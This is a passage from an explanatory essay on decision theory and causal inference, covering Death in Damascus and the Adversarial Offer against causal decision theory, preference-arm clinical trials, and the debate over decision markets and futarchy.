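One response is to look for a theory whose advice doesn't change as the chooser makes up their mind. But Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory of this kind satisfies the Sure Thing Principle. According to this principle, roughly, people who would prefer an option whether or not an event happens should prefer it even when they don't know if the event will happen. The argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem relies on a causal version of this principle, so a causalist can't give it up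 lightly.

Soares and Levinstein also describe a case where deliberation can't help. The man can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk to the gods. He values that talk at $1,501. As before, Death will be wherever he goes.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
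| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Followers of EDT and FDT climb and get $500. A causalist doesn't climb, because either city is better than Olympus wherever Death is, and gets nothing. Soares and Levinstein offer this as a more general counterexample to CDT. It seems less decisive than that, because a causalist who has already turned down a million dollars on the same grounds is unlikely to change their mind for $500.

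### A coin that Death can't predict

In Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014), a merchant in Damascus offers to sell a man the use of a coin. Death can predict everything the man does, including whether he buys, but not how the coin lands. Suppose the coin costs $1 and travel is now free. The man is sure to die if he decides for himself, but has a 50% chance of surviving if he lets the coin decide.

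Followers of CDT nevertheless won't buy the coin. Let *d* be the probability that Death is in Damascus. Going to Aleppo is worth 1,000*d* dollars, staying is worth 1,000(1 − *d*), and the coin is worth 500 − 1 = 499. The first two add up to $1,000, so whatever *d* is, at least one of them is worth $500 or more, which beats the coin. Followers of EDT and FDT compare the coin's $499 with zero and buy it.

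In an undergraduate dissertation on the problem, Lu defends CDT in three steps. First, if the man can make up his mind at random, or toss a penny of his own, he has no reason to pay for the merchant's coin. The case therefore works only if Death can predict every free way of randomising.

Lu then asks how Death could do that. Death can't be extrapolating from the man's past, because the man has never met Death before. Lu argues that simulating the man's thinking wouldn't help either, because the simulation would reach the point where he is undecided, and how he breaks the tie would look random from there. This second argument is weak, because something can look random to the man and still follow from the state of his brain, just as the output of a computer's random number generator follows from its starting number.

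Finally, Lu compares penalty kicks against two goalkeepers who each save 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that picks the side at random at the last moment but leaves a small scar. One goalkeeper reads the kicker's muscles and face just before the shot. The gadget defeats this, and everyone agrees the kicker should use it. The other goalkeeper picks a side as the kicker walks onto the pitch, then closes their eyes. Lu thinks the gadget is useless here, and that people want to buy the merchant's coin because they confuse the two goalkeepers.

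The comparison shows how easily people might confuse the two cases. But if the second goalkeeper really saves 99% of shots taken without the gadget, kickers who refuse it will score 1% of the time and those who accept it will score 50% of the time. Lu concedes that causalists would fare badly in Ahmed's case and blames the situation, as causalists do in Newcomb's problem.

In a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, another supporter of CDT points out that the outcome depends on exactly what Death can foresee. The table gives the post's results in dollars, using the prices above. "Tie-break" means whatever determines the choice of a causalist who is still undecided.

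| Death can foresee | Average for CDT | Average for EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $500 | $499 |
| The coin only | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break only (Ahmed's case) | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

The post then argues that even in Ahmed's case CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided. If Death can foresee the tie-break, being undecided means certain death, so each option looks better. But none of the options is stable either. CDT therefore recommends nothing, which the post calls "a little awkward". It suggests that one could still rank the unstable states, and that buying the coin would come first.

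The post's best point is about how much EDT would have the man give up for the coin, which is anything worth up to $500. Suppose the merchant asks for his arms. If the man is confident that he will agree, he should think Death is equally likely to be in either city. He could then go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep his arms. An evidentialist would answer that people who reason like this keep their arms but die.

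### The Adversarial Offer

Death's victims lose whatever they do, so a causalist can blame the loss on bad luck. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a case where the chooser could walk away at no cost but CDT still leads them to lose money.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box they expected the buyer not to take. If they expected the buyer to take neither, both boxes contain $3. The seller predicts correctly 75% of the time. The buyer knows all this and has no way of randomising that the seller can't predict.

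Someone who pays $1 for a box finds $3 in it only if the prediction was wrong. That happens 25% of the time, so the average return is 75 cents.

A causalist reasons differently, because the boxes are already full or empty. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2, and *p*₀ the probability that the seller predicted neither. Box 1 contains money unless the seller predicted box 1, so its chance of being full is *p*₀ + *p*₂. For box 2 the chance is *p*₀ + *p*₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

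$$(p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0 \geq 1$$

At least one of the boxes is therefore at least 50% likely to be full. That box has an expected value of at least $1.50 and costs $1, so CDT recommends buying it. Once the buyer has paid, they will agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

An evidentialist expects to lose 25 cents on either box and declines. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that an agent following FDT, or another theory that favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, would also decline.

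The seller can be right less than 75% of the time, as long as they beat a coin toss and adjust the prize. Suppose the seller is right 55% of the time and sets the prize at $2.10 instead of $3. A causalist still values the box more likely to hold the prize at $1.05 or more, but buyers get only 94.5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making the prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A causalist who knows they will buy a box on Tuesday expects to lose 25 cents on it, so they pay the 20 cents. They lose 20 cents for certain, though they could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An evidentialist would also pay on Monday if they knew they would turn into a causalist overnight.

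### How causalists answer the seller

Most people are somewhat predictable even when it costs them money. This weakens an objection some causalists may raise, that nobody could set this up because a good causalist would be too hard to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic computer program is completely predictable to anyone who has its code, and it would be odd if that prevented it from following CDT.

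A buyer with a coin that the seller can't predict could toss it to pick a box. The box would then be full half the time, for an average gain of 50 cents. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking the better-looking box, so it doesn't tell the buyer to toss one. The seller could also watch for coins and empty both boxes if they see one.

In the Adversarial Offer, buyers regret every option as soon as they settle on it, including buying nothing, since a seller who foresaw that would have filled both boxes. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises the possibility that one of its arguments shows nobody could actually arrange this offer, but leaves the question open. The argument would have to rule out even a seller who is right 55% of the time, which seems hard to do.

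In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer attack, which evaluates the boxes with the beliefs the buyer had before deliberating. Schwarz thinks a choice should still look best when the buyer makes it. No option here does, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer will break the tie, the buyer makes a profit and does better than an evidentialist. If the seller can foresee it, even indecision is unstable. Schwarz thinks that buying neither box is still intuitively better than buying one, but could understand someone who said that rationality then neither permits nor forbids anything. That view avoids recommending a loss, but it also doesn't recommend keeping the dollar.

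Other causalists might commit on Monday to the best plan for both days, which is to refuse both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that this solves only the two-day version. It also has a strange consequence in Newcomb's problem, where the right answer could then depend on whether the chooser had made some trivial decision, such as whether to eat a peppermint, before the prediction.

A more promising change is to let the buyer admit that they don't know the probabilities. They could consider several sets of probabilities, including one where box 1 is 25% likely to be full and another where box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Each box then has a worst-case expected loss of 25 cents, so the buyer declines. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are. This seems to deal with the seller better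 than the other repairs that keep the core of CDT, but it makes the buyer too cautious with everyone else. If the seller had filled one box at random, this buyer would turn down a purchase worth 50 cents on average.

Schwarz is more troubled by a case from Gallow in which CDT's advice is bad but stable at the point where the chooser loses money. The chooser takes one of three boxes, and can then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes based on which one it predicted the chooser would end up with.

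| Predicted final box | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

Suppose someone holds box A. Box B contains $100 more than A, whether the predictor expected them to keep A or to swap. So a causalist pays $60 to swap, whichever box they started with, and finds nothing in the new one. An evidentialist keeps the first box and loses nothing.

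Schwarz compares this with Newcomb's problem. A causalist's first box contains −$100 and an evidentialist's contains $0. The predictor has treated causalists worse, but it did so because they pay to swap.

### What causalists say against EDT and FDT

EDT and FDT do well with these predictors, but causalists have cases of their own. In one from *Decision and Foreknowledge* (Gallow 2021), the chooser must take either the left box or the right one. A reliable predictor has put $100 in each box if they expected the chooser to take the left one, and $10 in each if they expected the right. According to EDT, the chooser must take the left box. Gallow thinks the choice makes no difference, since both boxes contain the same amount.

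Gallow also explains why the choice seems to matter. As the chooser leans left, they become more confident that the boxes hold $100, and as they lean right, they become less confident. They control their own confidence, which feels like controlling the money. A friend who could see into the boxes would have no reason to hope they chose one box over the other. FDT also favours the left box if the prediction depends on the chooser's reasoning, and a follower of FDT would deny that the control is an illusion.

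Soares and Levinstein themselves reject EDT because of a case they call XOR Blackmail. A householder has heard that their house may have termites, which would cost them $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the house has termites, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is sound and the householder will pay, or it has termites and they won't. For someone who has received the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house is sound, so an evidentialist pays.

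Suppose 10 houses in 1,000 have termites. If all the owners would pay, the predictor writes to the 990 with sound houses and collects $990,000. If none of them would, the predictor writes only to the 10 with termites and collects nothing. Either way, 10 houses have termites. Neither a causalist nor a follower of FDT pays, because an owner's reasoning affects whether they get a letter but not whether their house has termites.

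FDT therefore gives the answers that Soares and Levinstein want in both groups of cases, but applying it requires knowing what depends on the chooser's reasoning, which is often unclear. Arbital discusses an "updateless" relative of FDT, which picks the best general policy for responding to Death's warnings. That policy depends on how Death decides whom to warn. If Death warns people only when the warning won't save them, and otherwise collects them without one, the best policy is to stay in Damascus, because people who flee when warned can die of the dangers in either city. But if Death spares everyone whom a warning would save, the best policy is to respond to a warning by going somewhere very safe, such as next to a good hospital. Anyone who hears the warning will still die, but people with this policy will hear it less often.

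The method of prediction also matters, and FDT applies most clearly when Death simulates the man's thinking. *When to take one box, when to take two* considers a predictor who instead sorts people into categories and bases predictions on what earlier participants did. Those participants also had ways of deciding, so one might suppose that they would have chosen differently if the present chooser's reasoning had come out differently. FDT has no agreed rule for how similar two people's reasoning must be for this to hold.

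## How experiments and markets can separate the effects

A clinic that offers two treatments for back pain usually doesn't know what causes its patients' results, unlike the chooser in the decision theorists' puzzles. Suppose its patients can pick an exercise class or tablets, and half pick each. Three months later, those who picked the class average 70 out of 100 for how well they can move, and those who picked tablets average 50. The class may be the better treatment, or it may attract people who would have done well anyway. It may also work only for people who choose it, because others wouldn't put much effort into the exercises.

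The table gives scores that fit each explanation, including the scores patients would have had on the treatment they didn't pick.

| Explanation | Class-pickers, on the class | Class-pickers, on tablets | Tablet-pickers, on the class | Tablet-pickers, on tablets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class is better | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Class-pickers do better on anything | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| The class works only if chosen | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

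The clinic sees only the first and last columns of scores, which are the same in every row. If it stopped offering tablets and sent everyone to the class, the average would rise from 60 to 70 under the first explanation and stay at 60 under the other two. The clinic could not find out which explanation is true by observing more patients of the same kind.

### What a randomised trial leaves out

In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets which treatment, so each group contains about the same mix of people who would have picked the class and people who would have picked tablets. Each explanation then predicts different averages. If the class is better, the averages will be 70 for the class and 50 for tablets. If class-pickers do better on anything, both groups will average 60. If the class works only when chosen, the averages will be 60 for the class and 50 for tablets. In the notation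 for interventions, the trial estimates the score given do(class), while the clinic's records give the score given class.

But a 10-point gap would also appear if the class added 10 points for everyone. The trial measures the average effect of being assigned a treatment, across people who wanted it and people who didn't, so it can hide differences between them. Suppose half the patients would pick the class, and would score 70 on it and 60 on tablets. The other half would pick tablets, and would score 50 on them and 40 on the class. Each treatment would average 55 in the trial, so they would look equally good. But every patient does 10 points better on the treatment they prefer, and a clinic that let them choose would average 60.

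A trial can also change how people behave. Chahine and Aban (2024) point out in *Likelihood based inferences for trials incorporating participant’s treatment choice* that participants know which other treatment they could have received, and may lose motivation if they don't get the one they wanted. Blinding prevents this by keeping patients from knowing which treatment they are on, but it is impossible for a treatment like an exercise class. An unblinded trial is therefore like the lottery test without the seal. People with strong preferences may also refuse to join, which *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial* lists as a reason trial results may not apply to ordinary patients.

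### Randomising who gets to choose

In 1989 the statistician Gerta Rücker proposed a trial with two lotteries. The first assigns participants to a random arm or a choice arm. The second assigns treatments within the random arm, while people in the choice arm pick their own.

Call the treatments A and B, and let α be the share of the choice arm who pick A and β the share who pick B. Write μ_A and μ_B for the average results of the two treatments in the random arm. In the double subscripts below, the first letter is the treatment people get and the second is the one they prefer. The choice arm supplies μ_AA and μ_BB. Nobody there gets a treatment they didn't want, so the other two averages have to come from the random arm, which should contain the same mix of preferences:

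$$\mu_{AB} = \frac{\mu_A - \alpha\,\mu_{AA}}{\beta}, \qquad \mu_{BA} = \frac{\mu_B - \beta\,\mu_{BB}}{\alpha}$$

Walter, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials*, define the effects as follows:

$$\text{treatment effect} = \mu_A - \mu_B$$

$$\text{selection effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{AA} + \mu_{BA}) - (\mu_{AB} + \mu_{BB})\right]$$

$$\text{preference effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{AA} - \mu_{BA}) - (\mu_{AB} - \mu_{BB})\right]$$

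The selection effect is how much better people who prefer A do than people who prefer B, averaged over both treatments. The preference effect is half the difference between A's advantage over B among people who prefer A and its advantage among people who prefer B.

At the clinic whose ordinary trial found no difference, half the choice arm pick the class and average 70, and the other half pick tablets and average 50. Both groups in the random arm average 55. Then μ_AB is (55 − 35)/0.5, or 40, and μ_BA is (55 − 25)/0.5, or 60. The treatment effect is 0, the selection effect is 20 and the preference effect is 10. The 20-point gap in the clinic's records therefore came entirely from who picked the class.

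A preference effect of 10 doesn't show that choosing a treatment improves it. Perhaps patients know what suits them, and the class would have helped the same people just as much if a sealed lottery had assigned them to it. Or perhaps people try harder at something they wanted to do. The formulas also assume that people who want the class do equally well whether they pick it or get it by lottery. If picking added 2 points to everyone's score, the estimated preference effect in this example would rise by 4.

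A trial could isolate the effect of picking by asking people in the random arm, before the lottery, what they would have chosen, then comparing those who wanted the class and were given it with those in the other arm who picked it. Chahine and Aban note that such trials don't usually record these preferences. They also describe a trial of a programme for older women with heart disease that avoided one source of disappointment. The researchers divided the women into the two arms before contacting them and told neither arm about the other, so women in the random arm didn't know that others could choose.

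The design's biggest practical problem is that it needs many people. Walter and colleagues apply it to a trial of surgery against medical treatment for heavy menstrual bleeding, with results for 227 women. In the random arm, the average bleeding score, where lower is better, was 5.1 after surgery and 17.2 with medical treatment, a difference of 12.1 (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 15.1). The preference effect was 0.9, but its interval runs from about −12 to 14, so the trial could have missed a preference effect as large as the effect of surgery.

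One reason is that 90 of the 130 women in the choice arm stated no preference. Their information sheet had invited them to speak up if they felt "strongly", which may have discouraged women with milder preferences from stating them. After entering the study, 41 women in the random arm and 5 in the choice arm refused to take part, so the two arms may no longer have been comparable.

Walter and colleagues' variance formula implies that measuring the preference effect requires a large trial, even if everyone has a preference. With half the participants in each arm and choices evenly split, it takes four times as many people as measuring a treatment effect equally precisely in an ordinary trial. If 90% of people would pick the same treatment, it takes about 41 times as many.

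### Do patients do better on the treatment they prefer?

Single trials are usually too small, so the best evidence comes from pooling them. *Patients’ preferences within randomised trials* (2008) combined data on 1,398 patients whose preferences researchers had recorded before randomly assigning their treatment. Patients who got their preferred treatment improved by 0.16 standard deviations more than patients with no preference (95% interval 0.01 to 0.31). Patients who got the treatment they didn't want did about as well as those with no preference, so disappointment doesn't seem to have done much harm. Patients who got their preference improved by 0.15 standard deviations more than those who didn't get theirs, but the interval of −0.04 to 0.34 includes no effect.

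In mental health, *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* (2025) reports that patients who chose their treatment, or got the one they preferred, ended up less depressed by 0.17 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.27). This is a small effect, meaning that a patient who gets their preference has about a 55% chance of doing better than one who doesn't. There were too few doubly randomised trials to analyse separately. An earlier pooled estimate by Swift and colleagues, cited in *Choosing between Internet-based psychodynamic versus cognitive behavioral therapy for depression*, was larger, at 0.31 (0.20 to 0.43).

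Patients who get their preference are also more likely to stay in treatment. Swift and colleagues estimated that their odds of dropping out were 41% lower (22% to 56%). This makes the other results harder to interpret. If the unhappiest patients leave, those who stay will look better than the whole group would have, and the trial will understate the benefit of getting one's preference.

The main weakness is that patients have to know which treatment they are getting to be pleased about it, and many trials measure outcomes by asking those same patients how they feel. Someone who is glad to have got the class may report less pain without being able to move any better. *The effect of patients' preference on outcome*, on a trial that compared freezing warts with treating them with salicylic acid, relied on health professionals' reports and found no preference effect. It points out that the 2008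 review included only trials with self-reported outcomes. But most of those trials concerned muscles and joints, so the condition being treated could also explain the difference.

By contrast, *Taking a chance* describes a weight-loss trial where preference affected weight, cholesterol, glucose and insulin. Blood tests don't depend on how generously patients answer questions. People may well keep to a diet better if they wanted it, whereas the wart patients who got their preference kept to their treatment no better than the others. Most likely, preference has a small real effect where it changes what patients do, and self-reports exaggerate that effect by an unknown amount.

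### Decision markets

A company can't appoint two chief executives to the same job and compare them, but it can pay people for accurate forecasts of how each option would turn out. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which have a separate market for each option. The decision-maker takes the option with the best forecast, and traders in the other markets get their money back. Hanson later called government by such markets "futarchy".

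A market price conditional on an option being chosen can differ from the option's effect. Suppose a new chief executive would add $5 to a company's share price, whether or not the company is in hidden trouble. Under the present chief executive, the shares will be worth $60 if there is trouble and $100 if there isn't. Traders think trouble is 50% likely, but the board knows whether there is trouble. Boards like this one dismiss the chief executive in 80% of cases with trouble and 10% of cases without.

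Out of 200 such companies, 90 would dismiss their chief executive, and 80 of those 90 would be in trouble. Shares in the 90 companies would average $69. Only 20 of the 110 companies that kept their chief executive would be in trouble, and shares in those 110 would average $93. Well-informed traders should set these prices, but a board that chose the option with the higher price would keep a chief executive whose departure would be worth $5 a share.

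Hidden trouble plays the same role here as the lesion in the smoking case, and a board that followed these prices would be acting as an evidentialist. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* credits Caspar Oesterheld with making this connection in 2017. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), describes an election in which the chance of a nuclear attack would be 2/7 if one intervened to make either candidate win. Without intervention, the chance still differs depending on who wins, so traders would price the candidates differently.

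### Paying for honest forecasts

Traders may also have a reason to lie. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes B's figure is right but A's should be 70%.

Suppose the manager pays forecasters $10,000 times the amount by which they reduce the squared error of the previous forecast. Raising A from 60% to 70% would then earn the expert $700 if A finishes on time and lose $1,300 if A doesn't, for an average gain of $100. But if the expert is honest, the manager hires B, cancels the bets on A and pays nothing. If the expert instead pushes B's forecast down to 69%, the manager hires A and the expert gains $100 on average. The lie about B costs the expert nothing, because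 the manager never finds out how B would have done. The manager ends up with a 70% chance of the job finishing on time instead of 80%.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no way of scoring forecasts removes this temptation if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. The remedy of Chen and colleagues is to give every option some chance of being taken, then divide each payment by that chance. Let *d*ₐ be the probability of taking option *a*, and *s*ₐ the payment the forecaster could expect if the decision-maker were sure to take it. The expected total is

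$$\sum_a d_a \cdot \frac{s_a}{d_a} = \sum_a s_a$$

A manager might hire the developer with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Only forecasts about the hired developer are scored, and each score is divided by the probability of that hire. The probabilities then cancel in the expected score, so forecasters gain nothing by influencing the decision.

| The expert | Chance that A is hired | Expected payment on A | Expected payment on B | Total |
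|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 10% | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Pushes B down to 69% | 90% | $100 | −$121 | −$21 |

Chen and colleagues also prove that every option needs some chance of being chosen. If the manager would never hire A, nothing the expert said about A could affect the expert's pay, so the expert would have no reason to be truthful about A. The result covers each forecast by itself, so a trader who forecasts more than once may still mislead others early and profit from correcting them later.

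Hiring the weaker developer one time in ten lowers the average chance of success only from 80% to 79%. But a forecast about an option with a 10% chance of being chosen earns $7,000 or loses $13,000. If the manager lowers that chance to 1%, the stakes rise to $70,000 and $130,000, and they grow without limit as the chance approaches zero. A manager with a fixed budget therefore can't make the chance as small as they would like.

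The promise to choose at random is also hard to believe, because when the lottery picks the weaker developer, the manager would rather ignore it and hire the stronger one. Experts who expect this again have a reason to misreport their forecasts to influence the choice. Chen and colleagues think decision markets probably need a more credible mechanism before anyone will use them.

In later work, Chen, Kash and Ruberry showed that a decision-maker can avoid randomising by asking a single expert to recommend an option. For example, an expert who gets a bonus if the project finishes on time has an incentive to recommend B. But relying on one expert gives up the market's main advantage, pooling what many people know. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explores proxy forecasts as another way to avoid randomising.

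### The dispute over conditional markets

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that conditional prices have a more basic problem than incentives to lie. The example has two coins, each with its own market. When the markets close, someone flips the coin with the higher price, and contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads.

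Coin A is slightly better, but a trader should pay more for B. If others discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the flip will go ahead and the trader will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, who learned the truth about B a day before the market closed. Before then, they bid B far above A, according to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in his reply. Like a performatively stable model, such a price can be accurate about the flips that take place and wrong about the rest.

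Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can fix this if a low final price cancels the bets. Two traders may agree about everything that would happen if the flip went ahead, but disagree about how the coin would have landed in the cases where it doesn't. Every formula gives them the same expected payout, so they will bid the same amount despite their disagreement. This fits Chen and colleagues' result that every option needs some chance of being taken, however poor its forecast.

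A commenter replied that the distortion matters only for options that are unlikely to be chosen. A trader can overbid safely while a refund is likely, but once the price is high enough to trigger the flip, the bet will not be refunded. This is a good answer if everyone knows when the decision will be made and no new information will arrive before then. In Bailey's experiment, the prices were right by the time the market closed.

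Dynomight responded with a case where traders don't know the timing. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close and an equal chance that someone reveals the truth about B. Let *P* be the price of B before either happens. If the markets close first, someone flips B and the contract is worth 59 cents on average. If the truth comes out first, the contract is worth $1 in 59% of cases and a refund of *P* in the others:

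$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59 + 0.41P)$$

This gives a price of about 74 cents. Half the time, the markets close while B is still overpriced. Choosing B over A then lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but traders would choose B even if coin A landed heads 70% of the time.

In the comments on the original post, Dynomight asked Hanson whether market prices would in general converge to P(A | do(B)). Hanson answered that they converge to the most profitable conditional estimate, and that this is the one to use for decisions. That doesn't answer the question, since the most profitable estimates in the chief executive example are $69 and $93.

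In a later, more precise reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in both coin cases are badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. The bias arises when new information appears after traders set a price but before someone decides. Hanson had discussed this "decision selection bias" since 1999 and thinks it is usually avoidable. He recommends that people with inside information be allowed to trade and that the decision-maker announce a decision just before making it. If the timing is uncertain, he suggests opening a fresh market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. Traders would then price coin B at 59 cents, because they would assume that someone is about to flip it.

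These measures would also help with the chief executive if the board reveals what it knows or trades on it, though a board that is hiding trouble may not want to do either. The measures wouldn't satisfy a causalist in every case. Suppose a market decided whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor had already predicted the market's decision. No new information would arrive between the price and the decision, but traders would still value one box at $990,000 and two at $11,000.

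Random decisions solve the problem more generally. *Decision Selection Bias*, also by Hanson, suggests rolling two dice and, if both show a one, tossing a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Traders bet only on what will happen in that case, where the decision reveals nothing because the coin makes it. But two ones come up only once in 36 rolls on average, and traders will put little effort into bets that are usually cancelled.

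Hanson prefers to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise have passed, because adopting a bad policy at random could be expensive. This is supposed to give a good estimate of what happens without a proposal. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and this seems right. If 20 proposals in 100 would have passed, one of them is rejected at random, and an estimate based on all 81 rejections will mostly reflect the 80 that failed on their merits.

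The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their titles suggest. Dynomight wants more conditional markets, but would treat their prices like observational statistics. He expects any way of getting causal estimates from them to involve some sacrifice. Hanson thinks good timing and open information will usually be enough, and hopes to test this in laboratory experiments.

### Testing decision theories by experiment

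Experiments might also help to choose between theories of rational choice. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) proposes judging a decision theory as a pharmacologist judges a drug, by how well people who use it do when everything else is equal. The experiments are imaginary, and their results follow from the description of the problem. Greene takes the idea partly from the economist Thomas Schelling. If two people in separate rooms win a prize for both naming heads or both naming tails, the standard axioms don't favor either answer, and picking at random wins half the time. Most people say heads and win more often, and Schelling thought this success was enough to make their rule rational.

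In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the experimenter varies. Suppose the predictor has already filled the boxes, and a lottery then tells each person whether to take one or both. Both groups are equally likely to find the million, so those who take both boxes end up $1,000 richer on average. Now suppose the lottery assigns people a decision theory before the prediction. Those whose theory favours one box average $990,000, and the others average $11,000. In the smoking lesion, the group that smokes does better in both experiments, because neither smoking nor holding a particular decision theory causes the lesion.

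Greene thinks that causalists who disagree about Newcomb's problem are really disagreeing about whether to test acts or theories. Greene favours testing theories, because it would be odd if rational people did worse than others with the same abilities, beliefs and luck. Greene rejects the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality, arguing that it rewards people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. A demon who killed everyone who followed CDT would be different, and the deaths wouldn't count against CDT, just as poisoning patients who took a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment doesn't work.

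But no experiment can show whether to vary the act or the theory. A causalist can accept both results and say that someone standing in front of the boxes has only an act left to choose. The test of theories also gives a different answer if the prediction came before the chooser was born, because adopting a theory then has no effect on the money. Greene says that such a case doesn't test the chooser's rationality at all, whereas a follower of FDT would still take one box.

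Greene considers a different objection the largest obstacle. Most decision theorists hold that what people should do depends on what they believe, even if they are mistaken, and it is unclear how anyone could experiment on a point of view. Greene answers by imagining a situation where the real chances match the chooser's beliefs and working out the average results there. Philosophers already do this without saying so. Nozick's original chooser only has great confidence in the predictor, and we can't infer who gets rich from that unless the confidence is justified.

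The method is hard to apply to Death in Damascus, because the man's beliefs keep changing and there is no fixed situation in which to test fleeing. Greene replies that this is no reason to ignore results from cases where such a test is possible. One can still test theories in Death in Damascus, and when the man can buy a coin that Death can't predict, the test favours theories that tell him to buy it.
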